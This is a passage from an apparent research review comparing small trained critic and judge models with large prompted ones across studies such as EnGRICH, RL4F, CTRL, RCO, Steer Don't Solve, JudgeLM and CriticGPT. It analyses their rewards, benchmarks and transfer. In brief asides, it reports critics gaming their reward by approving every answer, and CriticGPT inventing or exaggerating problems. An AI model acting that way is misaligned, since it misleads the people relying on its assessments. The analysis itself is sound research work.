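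That second benchmark has 5,717 answers across 14 kinds of task, from charts and mathematics to the aesthetics of photographs. LLaVA-Critic's lead over Phi-4 was much smaller there, with correlations of 0.402 and 0.303, and Gemini did better than both at 0.459. Phi-4 gave exactly the same score as the human rater slightly more often, 34.2% of the time against 32.2% for LLaVA-Critic and 32.1% for Gemini. LLaVA-Critic's correlation also varied widely between tasks, from 0.09 on AI-generated images to 0.51 on charts. Some of the disagreement comes from the human scores, because only one person rated each answer.

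A critic most needs to recognise bad answers. On answers that people gave the lowest score, 1, LLaVA-Critic's scores were too high by 1.73 points on average, Phi-4's by 1.98 and Gemini's by 0.89. Specialised training helped the small model a little compared with Phi-4, but the large commercial model's error was about half that of either. Gemini's size is unknown, and its advantage may owe as much to general training as to scale. These results cover only scores, so they do not show which model would explain the flaws best.

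### Learning from human critiques

Even when critics are tested against human scores, the teacher still influences their training. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to base the training on human critiques as well. Their judges read two answers to a question, write a critique that compares them and choose the better answer. The method is meant to prevent the unsound reasoning that Lai and colleagues found in judges rewarded only for correct verdicts.

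The training data has 60,000 pairs of answers. People wrote critiques for 12,000 of them, and the other 48,000 have only a label for the preferred answer. Training works as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should cover.
2. A small model learns to produce such a list from the question and the two answers alone, so that it can also do this where no human critique exists.
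3. Another small model checks the judge's critique against the list and labels each point as a match, missing or incorrect.
4. The judge receives no reward for choosing the wrong answer. For the right answer it receives 1 point plus a bonus for covering the key points correctly.

If *m* points match, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, the bonus is proportional to

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

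A critique that matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both of the other points, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, because a false claim lowers the score more than an omission. When every attempt at a question chooses the wrong answer, the judge is allowed to revise one critique. It can see the key points but isn't told the right choice.

The team applied the method to Qwen3-4B and to Google's open model Gemma3-12B. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, where random guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

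| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| SFT on the human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right choice only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Training added 6 to 7 points, while the larger model led by only 0.2 points before training and 1.1 points after it. The two models belong to different families, so this small gap is weak evidence about size. Simply copying human critiques helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one, so how the team used the critiques mattered more than having them.

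The gains extended beyond benchmarks that resembled the training data. The 4-billion-parameter judge improved by 5.0 and 2.9 points on the two benchmarks that share a source with that data. On the other five, it improved by 1.8 to 13.1 points, about 7 on average. This is much stronger evidence of transferable skill than CriticGen's result on Feedback Bench, though these benchmarks measure the judge's choice between two answers, not its critique.

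Li and colleagues also examined the critiques on held-out questions that had human critiques. With the larger judge, 17.1% of correct choices were based on an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when the team removed the bonus for key points. The judges' accuracy and critiques both improved as the team increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000, and the gains were already visible with a few thousand.

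The method reduces the dependence on teacher models but does not remove it. People decide which points matter, so the judge does not have to reproduce a large model's opinion of an answer. But Qwen3.7-Max interprets what people wrote and labels the example critiques used to train the checking model, and GPT-5.5 rates how well the finished critiques agree with the human ones. If both models miss a certain kind of error in a critique, neither training nor evaluation will penalise it.

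*EnGRICH* also does not compare its judges with a large prompted model. The other models in its results have at most 14 billion parameters. The best of them, UniRRM-14B, averaged 71.15%, slightly ahead of both *EnGRICH* judges, but it was trained differently and on different data.

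## Trials in which another model acts on the critique

Researchers can also test a critique by checking whether it helps another model improve its answer. In the usual trial, a model with frozen parameters answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the frozen model revises it. Researchers score the critic by the success of the revision, so it gets credit for any comment that helps, including one that a large teacher model would have missed.

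The score depends on how often a revision repairs a wrong answer and how often it breaks a correct one. Suppose a share *p* of the first answers is correct, and revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. Afterwards the share of correct answers is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic that leads a model to fix 30% of its wrong answers (*r* = 0.3) and spoil 10% of its correct ones (*b* = 0.1). One round of revision raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 10% to 36%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 80% would fall to 78%. The same critic can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the model it advises. When most answers are already correct, a critic can score well by approving everything, a behavior that also appeared in *Critique-RL*.

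### A critic 200 times smaller than the model it advised

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used this design to train critics for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that outsiders could use but not change. The critic was T5-large, an open model with 770 million parameters.

The team first trained the critic by SFT on example critiques, then with PPO. In the PPO stage the critic wrote a critique, GPT-3 revised its answer, and the critic's reward was the similarity of the revision to a reference answer. For summaries and for plans of everyday activities, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure overlap in words and phrases. For sorting a list of words into alphabetical order, it was

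1 − (word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list).

A list that lacks one of its four words would earn 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The table compares revisions based on different critiques. In the first row, GPT-3 received only the instruction to improve its answer.

| Source of the critique | Plans (ROUGE-1) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Correctly sorted lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
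| None | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| Critic after SFT | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9 |
| Critic after SFT and PPO | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| Reference critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9 |

The reference critiques show how much GPT-3 could improve with good feedback. The fully trained critic achieved about a quarter of that possible gain on plans, a fifth on summaries and almost none on sorting. On sorting, SFT alone made the results much worse, because 63.7% of GPT-3's lists were already correct before any revision. The errors in the SFT examples, which a program had created, did not resemble GPT-3's own. PPO reversed this loss because it rewarded the critic for its effect on GPT-3.

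Akyürek and colleagues also varied the critic's size from 60 to 770 million parameters on the planning task. On this small set of 169 test examples, larger critics helped GPT-3 much more than smaller ones after PPO, the better training method, but not after SFT alone. The main results show that a small trained critic can help a far larger model, but not whether it can replace a large critic, because they do not include a large prompted critic for comparison.

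### Rewarding critiques when the program passes its tests

Xie and colleagues replaced similarity to a reference with a stricter reward based on whether the revised program passes its tests. Their method, CTRL, trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as the critic, while the same model without this training writes and revises the programs. Training uses 18,820 competitive programming problems and has two stages.

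In the first stage, the team creates example critiques:

1. The frozen model writes a program, and a test environment runs it.
2. The test results become a hint. For a program that passes, the hint asks for brief praise. For one that fails completely, it suggests starting again. For one that fails in part, it gives the error message and the failed test.
3. The model reads the program and the hint, and writes a critique with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
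4. The team removes the hint and trains the critic by SFT to produce the same critique from the problem and the program alone.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same program.
2. The frozen model revises the program once for each critique.
3. Each critique *i* earns a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 if its revised program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.
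4. The team compares each reward with the others in its group:

   *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

   where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation.
5. Training makes critiques with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how far the critic can change.

If two of eight critiques lead to working programs, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43. The successful critiques get 1.73 and the others −0.58. A problem on which every critique succeeds or every one fails has no effect on training. The team chose this comparison within groups because PPO was unstable here. PPO needs a second network to estimate how good each critique is, and that network's estimates were too noisy.

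Before revision, 7.88% of the programs for the CodeContests problems passed their tests. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the critic raised this only to 8.36%. After reinforcement learning, it raised the pass rate to 11.76% with one round of critique and 15.15% with three. One round fixed 4.73% of all programs and broke 0.85%.

The untrained model also reached 11.76% when it could read the test results before writing its critique. Training therefore made up for the missing test results, which suggests that the untrained model struggled mainly with finding the error rather than explaining it.

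SFT raised the score for correct verdicts, an average of two F1 scores, from 61.19 to 68.55, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.10. The success of revisions barely changed with SFT but rose by 3.4 points with reinforcement learning.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a model it had not trained with. The team reports relative improvements over repeated rounds on CodeContests of up to 23.5% for GPT-4o and up to 106.1% for the critic's own base model. The second figure is so large partly because few of the first programs passed.

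### Rewarding critiques when a judge prefers the revision

Most tasks have no tests to run. In refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), Yu and colleagues use a judge instead. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Four Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer prompts in dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and coding. The team keeps 8,000 answers.
2. The critic writes four critiques of each answer.
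3. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times for each critique.
4. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares every revision with the original answer, once in each order. The revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. The critique's reward, called its critique utility (CU), is the average of these ten scores *s*ⱼ:

   CU = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10.

6. Training moves the probability of each critique towards a target:

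   new probability / old probability = exp(CU/*β*) / *Z*,

   where *Z* is the average of exp(CU/*β*) over the four critiques.

The constant *β* controls how strongly the critic responds to differences in reward. With *β* = 0.5 and four critiques with utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the targets multiply the critiques' probabilities by 1.65, 1.11, 0.74 and 0.50. DPO uses only which critique in a pair is better, while this method also uses the size of the difference.

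Yu and colleagues report that their trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 critic surpasses the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, a general chat model with no critique training. The table lists two measures alongside this claim. The preference column is based on GPT-4's comparisons of revisions with first answers. The accuracy column is an unweighted average across ten benchmarks with checkable answers, where 37.9% of the first answers were correct.

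| Critic | Preference for revisions (0–100) | Accuracy after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, the model revises alone | 72.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion, untrained | 70.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion, untrained | 72.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion, trained | 81.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion, untrained | 75.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion, untrained | 82.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion, trained | 84.3 | 50.3 |

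The claim holds for Llama-2, and the trained 7-billion-parameter critic also led on each of the ten benchmarks. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 was a weak baseline, because revising with its critiques gave about the same results as revising without any critique.

The result was closer in the newer Llama-3 family. GPT-4 slightly preferred the revisions based on the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, but the untrained 70-billion-parameter model led on six of the ten benchmarks, including by about 5 points on both mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH. On questions with checkable answers, training made the small critic roughly equal to a model almost nine times its size.

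### Small critics that steer coding agents

The trials so far involve one answer and one revision, or a few rounds at most. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the critic advises an agent throughout a task of up to 150 steps. The test set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues from 12 Python projects, and a fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. Gandhi and colleagues gave every run with a critic the same first steps as the run without one, so that lucky early choices by the agent could not explain the difference between them.

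Their trained critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, counting only the best small critic for each agent. For four agents, that was the 4-billion-parameter critic trained with SFT and DPO, and for the other two it was the 8-billion-parameter critic trained with SFT. The table splits the 4-billion critic's gain into the effects of adding the untrained model, then training it with SFT on critiques from Claude Opus 4.6, then training it with DPO.

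| Agent | No critic (%) | Untrained 4B | SFT | DPO | Total, 4B | Total, 8B with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +5.6 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | +0.2 | +4.0 | +2.0 | +6.2 | +5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +5.0 | +11.8 | +10.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | +8.2 | +5.4 | +0.6 | +14.2 | +16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | −3.6 | +14.4 | +3.6 | +14.4 | +11.0 |
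| o3-mini | 19.0 | +1.4 | +7.2 | +0.6 | +9.2 | +10.4 |
| Average | 15.5 | +1.9 | +5.9 | +2.5 | +10.2 | +9.6 |

On average, training accounts for more than 80% of the 4-billion-parameter critic's gain, and SFT contributes more than twice as much as DPO. But the split varies widely, and for GLM-4.7-Flash the untrained critic supplied more than half of the gain.

The untrained critic may help partly by reminding agents to finish. It is instructed to recommend submitting soon once an agent passes step 100. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a fix in 36.0% of its runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 58.4%. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, these rates rose to 70.4% and 98.8%. The untrained critic also helped these two agents most. The team did not test such a reminder without a critic, so the value of the untrained critic's other advice is unclear.

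The best critics' six gains over no critic are all statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 8.4 points for the smallest gain and 12.1 to 19.9 for the largest. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the differences between critics for significance. A DPO gain of 0.6 points, for example, is three issues out of 500 and could easily be chance. For each critic, the table reports the better of two results, one with advice every five steps and one with advice every ten, which slightly favours critics over the baseline.

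### Format, substance and the gap to the teacher

SFT doubled the share of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs that followed the required format. Some of the 5.9 points gained from SFT must therefore come from learning the format, but the study does not measure how much. Separating the effect of format from that of content would require training a critic on correctly formatted critiques with unhelpful content. The gain from DPO is less likely to come from learning the format, because the better critique in each training pair had to be correct and clear, and the worse one had to be incorrect or unclear.

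Other evidence suggests that SFT taught more than format. The student and Opus largely agreed on which kinds of error an agent had made, with an F1 score of 0.74 overall and 0.91 for needlessly repeated steps. The student's main weakness was its advice on what to do next, which was correct and specific in 29% of critiques after SFT, compared with 67% for Opus. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a different model from the teacher, judged this comparison. The critic after DPO was not included.

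For the two Qwen agents, the 4-billion-parameter critic after DPO raised the success rate about a third as much as Opus did. But the agent and critic together cost $0.03 to $0.04 per issue with the 8-billion-parameter critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus. For Qwen3-Next-80B, adding the small critic lowered the total from $0.08 to $0.03, because the agent finished in fewer steps.

### Other agents, other languages and a flawed benchmark

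Gandhi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter critic only on the work of CWM-32B, a coding model that was not among the six agents. This critic still improved the two Qwen agents by 3.6 and 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 and 5.0 for the standard critic, whose training data included work by Qwen3-Next-80B. This training set had only 4,532 examples.

There is less evidence for programming languages other than Python. The training data contained only Python, and the team tested the 8-billion-parameter critic on 300 issues from Multi-SWE-Bench, which covers other languages. Success rose from 9.7% to 11.7% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 1.3% to 3.3% for Qwen3-32B, a gain of six issues each. The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages, but its detailed results give 2.0 points on nine. The team did not run an untrained critic on this test either, so the gains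 could come from having any critic at all, although the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic added only 0.6 and 1.2 points for the same agents on Python.

SWE-bench Verified has known faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark flawed in its review *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

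Every critic that advises a given agent faces the same faulty tests. These lower the highest possible score and hide some real improvements, but they are unlikely to give trained critics a false advantage. Earlier exposure to the problems is a bigger concern for the comparison with Opus. A large model that has memorized a published fix can steer an agent towards it, so some of Opus's lead may come from memory. The small critics may have a related advantage, because their 500 training tasks came from the same projects as the test issues, though the issues were different.

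All six agents were also weak on this benchmark, solving at most 21.6% of the issues alone. This left a critic much more to fix than if the agents had already solved most issues.

### Untrained critics as a control

Two studies from 2026 tested critics without critique training. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used separate models to write, criticise and revise each answer. They varied the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. The table shows results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each size effect is the difference between the best and worst results when one model's size varied. The last column shows the average benefit of a critic with 0.6 billion parameters over revision without critique, across different sizes of the other models.

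| Task | Effect of critic size | Effect of reviser size | Benefit of the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings (% correct) | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Summarising news (% of key points) | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles (% of cells) | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Speeding up programs (% successful) | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Writing a missing story sentence (GPT-4 rating) | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

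The critic's size mattered less than the reviser's, and results were similar with Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that the results are highly insensitive to the critic's size, but it still mattered on some tasks. For news summaries, the difference between critics of different sizes was larger than the average benefit of adding the smallest critic. In meeting planning the two were about equal.

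To see why larger critics helped so little, the team hand-rated 50 critiques from the smallest critic and 50 from the largest. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques and 70% of the largest's were free of misleading advice. The largest critic's main advantage was finding more errors. In one schedule, both critics noticed that a meeting was too short, but only the largest noticed that another meeting fell outside the person's free time. Size may have had its largest effect in meeting planning partly because a single broken constraint there makes the whole plan wrong.

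None of these critics had critique training, and all answers were limited to 700 tokens. The critics gained little from size in this setup, but the study did not test whether training would add more.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, paired stronger models with weak critics that had no dedicated training. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued answers from Phi-4 (14 billion) on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval). Qwen3-1.7B did the same for Qwen3-8B on 60 competition mathematics problems. The weak Qwen3 model solved 40.0% of those problems in one attempt, and the strong one solved 71.7%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong one reached 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

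The gains on the other tasks were uneven. On a single attempt, the critic raised Phi-4's accuracy by 1.5 points on science questions and 10.5 points on following instructions. When Phi-4 had 16 attempts and needed only one correct answer, the gains were 6.6 and 12.9 points.

The comparison gives the critic too much credit. Without a critic, the strong model wrote one fresh answer per attempt, but with a critic it wrote an answer and then revised it. The study did not test the strong model revising without a critique. Because the science questions are multiple choice, any revision that switches to another option also raises the chance that one of 16 attempts is right.

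Jin and colleagues, however, reused critiques across attempts. They took one critique of an answer to a question and applied it to all 16 first answers to that question. In one version they chose the critique at random, and in another they chose a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong answer, if there was one.

| Critique used (16 attempts) | Science questions (%) | Instructions (%) |
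|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Written for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On instruction-following tasks, a random critique kept about 83% of the gain and the worst kept 79%. Most of the improvement on these tasks therefore does not depend on the critic finding the flaw in a particular answer. It may come from a second attempt, or from general advice such as a reminder to check the instructions. On science questions, the content of the critique mattered more, and the worst critiques eliminated the gain.

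### How well revisions can rank critics

Critics are scored on the revised answer, so a reviser's mistakes can hide differences between them. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser's output was worse than both the first answer and the largest reviser's output from the same critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, the critique was wrong, and the small reviser followed it while the large one ignored it. Critics' scores can therefore move closer together because a weak reviser fails to benefit from a good critique or because a strong one ignores a bad critique.

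In the human ratings of Yu and colleagues, the trained critic's lead also shrank when people judged revised answers instead of critiques. People preferred critiques from the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 critic in 66.0% of cases and those from the untrained 70-billion-parameter model in 15.5%, a lead of about 50 points. When they compared the answers that the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had revised using these critiques, the trained critic won 43.0% to 23.5%, a lead of about 20 points. On question answering, people preferred the trained critic's critiques to those of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model by 20 points, but preferred the revisions based on the untrained model's critiques by 5 points, though each task had only 40 cases.

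The ranking can also reflect skills other than criticism. When Opus was free to suggest code changes, agents often copied its code, so its score partly measured its ability to solve the task. CriticGen's fine-tuned critic wrote the revised answer itself, so its score also reflected its skill as a reviser.

These trials can detect large effects, such as the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in CTRL or between a 4-billion-parameter critic and Opus. They are much less reliable for critics that are close in skill. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the confidence intervals for the gain over no critic extend about 3 to 4 points either way, while the 4-billion-parameter critic with DPO differs from the 8-billion-parameter critic with SFT by less than 4 points for every agent. If results in such a trial don't improve with critic size, it could be because larger critics write no better critiques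 or because the reviser doesn't use the better ones.

A better trial would have the reviser work both without a critique, as Akyürek and colleagues did, and with a critique written for a different answer, as Jin and colleagues did. It would use revisers of several sizes and report the answers they corrected separately from those they made wrong. It would also include reference critiques to show how much the reviser can improve. On the sorting task in *RL4F*, reference critiques improved GPT-3's score only from 65.9% to 75.9%, so even a perfect critic could have raised it by no more than about 10 points.

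## Tests outside the training domain

A small critic that beats a large prompted model on data like its training data may still lose to that model everywhere else. Developers cannot train a critic on every kind of answer it will meet. Whether critique training can replace size in general use therefore depends on how much of the gain survives a change of task. Test data can differ from training data in four ways:

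- The subject is new, as when a critic trained on mathematics reads answers about physics or finance.
- The answers come from a new source, such as another model, or contain a model's natural mistakes instead of planted ones.
- The format of the task is new. A judge that has only compared pairs of answers may have to score a single answer or read a longer conversation.
- The problems are harder, or the flaws are better hidden.

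Most tests combine several of these differences. Critique performance has usually dropped little when a different model wrote the answers, but it has sometimes dropped a lot when the format changed.

### New formats

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tried four fine-tuned judges from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. The first three tests in the table require a comparison and the last requires a score.

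| Judge | JudgeLM's test (% right) | PandaLM's test (% right) | Auto-J's test (% agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | none |
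| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about 3 points of GPT-4, and PandaLM trailed it by 7. Prometheus did better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 had supplied both Prometheus's training data and the reference scores. The same overlap makes CriticGen's lead over GPT-5 hard to interpret.

The judges' performance fell most when the format changed. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers, it was right only 24.6% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Huang and colleagues then had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, which raised the figure to 54.2%. About half of its gap to JudgeLM was therefore due to the format. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare answers, and when they scored single answers, their scores agreed with the references much less than GPT-3.5's did.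 Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, was the best of the small judges on every test except Prometheus's and JudgeLM's, though it had an advantage on its own test. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test, but it has almost twice as many parameters.

All four judges had trained only on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with several turns, they were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

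Better prompts did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 was more accurate on PandaLM's test when it reasoned before giving its verdict (70.0% against 64.4%). When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to do the same, both kept to the output format they had learned in training. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Worked examples can hurt large models too, as GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 75.8% to 64.9%.

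A reference answer can be an unfamiliar format for a judge that trained without one. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples without reference answers. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of test pairs without references but only 73.1% with them, although a reference should make judging easier. A judge trained with references reached 80.2% when it had them. A third judge, trained with the reference removed from a random share of examples, reached 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them. This kind of fragility is easy to fix if the developer knows in advance which formats the judge will receive.

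### Why the judges became narrow

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on a single task turned the judges into classifiers fitted to their training data. To test this, they trained three new models on the four judges' data. Two were versions of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. One wrote its judgments as text, and the other had a new output layer that gave only a verdict or score. The third, DeBERTa, is about 20 times smaller and also gave only a verdict or score. On JudgeLM's test, the three reached 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

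A test that resembles the training data can make size look irrelevant, because models of very different sizes can learn the same labelling habits. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa reached only 31.7%, against 47.6% for the Vicuna model that wrote text, perhaps because many of the inputs were too long for DeBERTa. Size also helped above 7 billion parameters. When Zhu and colleagues trained judges on 100,000 examples, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 83.7% at 7 billion parameters to 90.1% at 33 billion. Their 33-billion-parameter judge reached 85.4% with only 3,500 examples, which was higher than the 7-billion-parameter judge reached with 100,000.

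Huang and colleagues write that the judges lost their general abilities, but they did not run the same cross-tests on the models the judges were built from. Some of those models may never have had these abilities. Before it was trained as a judge, Vicuna-13B failed to give a usable pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's test. The judges' gap to GPT-4 on unfamiliar tasks therefore reflects both their narrow training and the much weaker models they started from.

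### New subjects

Zhu and colleagues report much better transfer for JudgeLM. They ran it on PandaLM's test, which has human labels and uses a format JudgeLM was trained on. About 49% of the questions belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's own benchmark, such as business, factual questions and summarising. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human labels 65.1% of the time and the 33-billion one 75.2%, a gain of about 10 points from size. Zhu and colleagues put GPT-4 at 66.5% and conclude that a fine-tuned judge can outperform its teacher. But they copied GPT-4's figure from the PandaLM paper, and Huang and colleagues measured 75.8% with a later version of GPT-4, which is about level with the largest JudgeLM.

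The 33-billion-parameter judge also did about as well as its teacher, GPT-4, on ToxicChat, a test of detecting toxic messages to chatbots. It was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for GPT-4 and 89.7% for OpenAI's specialised moderation service. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the error rates that Zhu and colleagues report imply that roughly one message in eight was toxic, so a model that called every message harmless would be right about 87% of the time. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly labelling harmless messages, all three systems got 60% to 61%. GPT-4 may also have been capable of more, since Huang and colleagues measured 94.5% accuracy on ToxicChat for their version of it with a different prompt.

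In another test, JudgeLM graded the answers of a model that describes images. It agreed with human graders 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4 with no worked examples in the prompt and 95.6% for GPT-4 with seven. JudgeLM cannot process images, so it read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer as text. Although the subject was new, the task was close to checking whether two texts agree.

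Huang and colleagues' results on new subjects were worse. In SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers, which is JudgeLM's own format. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM was right 82.5% of the time and GPT-4 98.8%, while the gap on JudgeLM's own test was less than 2 points. Auto-J scored 14 to 21 points below GPT-4 at detecting factual errors in question answering, summaries and dialogue. A prompt specifically about factual errors didn't help Auto-J, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that it no longer followed general instructions. However, a specific prompt raised its accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had kept some of that ability.

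The two teams' findings are compatible because their tests differed. Zhu and colleagues' best transfer results come from a 33-billion-parameter judge, while Huang and colleagues tested the 7-billion one. Zhu and colleagues also asked the judge for kinds of output it had been trained to produce, and in the image test gave it a reference answer. Huang and colleagues' worst results come from judges that had to produce a kind of output they had not been trained to produce. A small judge can thus be useful on new subjects and still fall further behind a strong prompted model than it does on familiar ones. Results from later studies also vary in how much of the training gain carries over. The *EnGRICH* judges gained 7 points on average on benchmarks unrelated to their training data, while CriticGen gained almost nothing on Feedback Bench.

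### A code critic on general answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on the "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which were for tasks that did not involve code. They used the version without search and sampled one critique per answer. Contractors who had the critiques lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without them.

Contractors marked down 24% of the "flawless" answers in which the critic had named a problem, while second raters working alone marked down 6% of "flawless" answers in general, so the gap between the two figures overstates the critic's benefit. If the critic had named a problem in 500 of 1,000 answers, contractors would have marked down 120, or 12% of the total. If it had named a problem in only 250, they would have marked down 60, or 6%, which is no better than the second raters. McAleese and colleagues do not report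 how often the critic named a problem.

The reviewers had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed. CriticGPT sometimes invents problems or exaggerates their severity, so a convincing false complaint could have lowered some ratings. A fairer comparison would give the answers that the critic had flagged to two groups of raters, one with the critiques and one without. The team would also have needed critiques of the same answers from prompted ChatGPT to find out whether training on code had helped. The experiment is still good evidence that a critic trained mostly on code can write useful critiques of other kinds of answer. The team also found that reviewers who started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

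### New sources of answers

*Self-Judge* tested more directly how judges handle answers from models they weren't trained on. The researchers trained a separate 13-billion-parameter judge for each of five models, using that model's answers to 30,000 instructions. To get training scores, they had each model rate its own answers against references written by GPT-4, then combined each rating with a measure of how similar the answer was to the reference. They then had each judge score the answers of the other four models.

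The judges' scores generally agreed with GPT-4's more closely than did the scores from an untrained method, which samples several answers to a question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of poor quality. The judge trained on Vicuna's answers transferred best. The researchers also used the judges to rank 95 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The average Kendall correlation with GPT-4's ranking was 0.63, so the judges and GPT-4 put roughly four out of five pairs of models in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, depending on which answers the judge had trained on.

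The judge trained on Vicuna's answers was also useful for another model. When it picked the best of 32 answers by WizardLM-13B, WizardLM's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.0% to 15.9%. But the study measured judges against GPT-4's scores throughout, so it cannot show that a small judge equals GPT-4. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also depended heavily on reference answers. On the team's own test questions, the small judges' correlation with GPT-4 was 0.59 without references, compared with 0.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With references, both reached 0.70.

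For CriticGPT, the new source of errors was ChatGPT's natural mistakes. On these, the version without the search could be less complete than prompted ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this is likely because reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious, so it made fewer but more accurate comments, and because its fine-tuning used less compute than ChatGPT's. With the search, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons. They preferred them to human critiques in 62.8%, down from more than 80% on inserted bugs. Some of that decline may be because people find the natural bugs easier to spot and so write better critiques of them.

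### A mathematics critic on physics and finance

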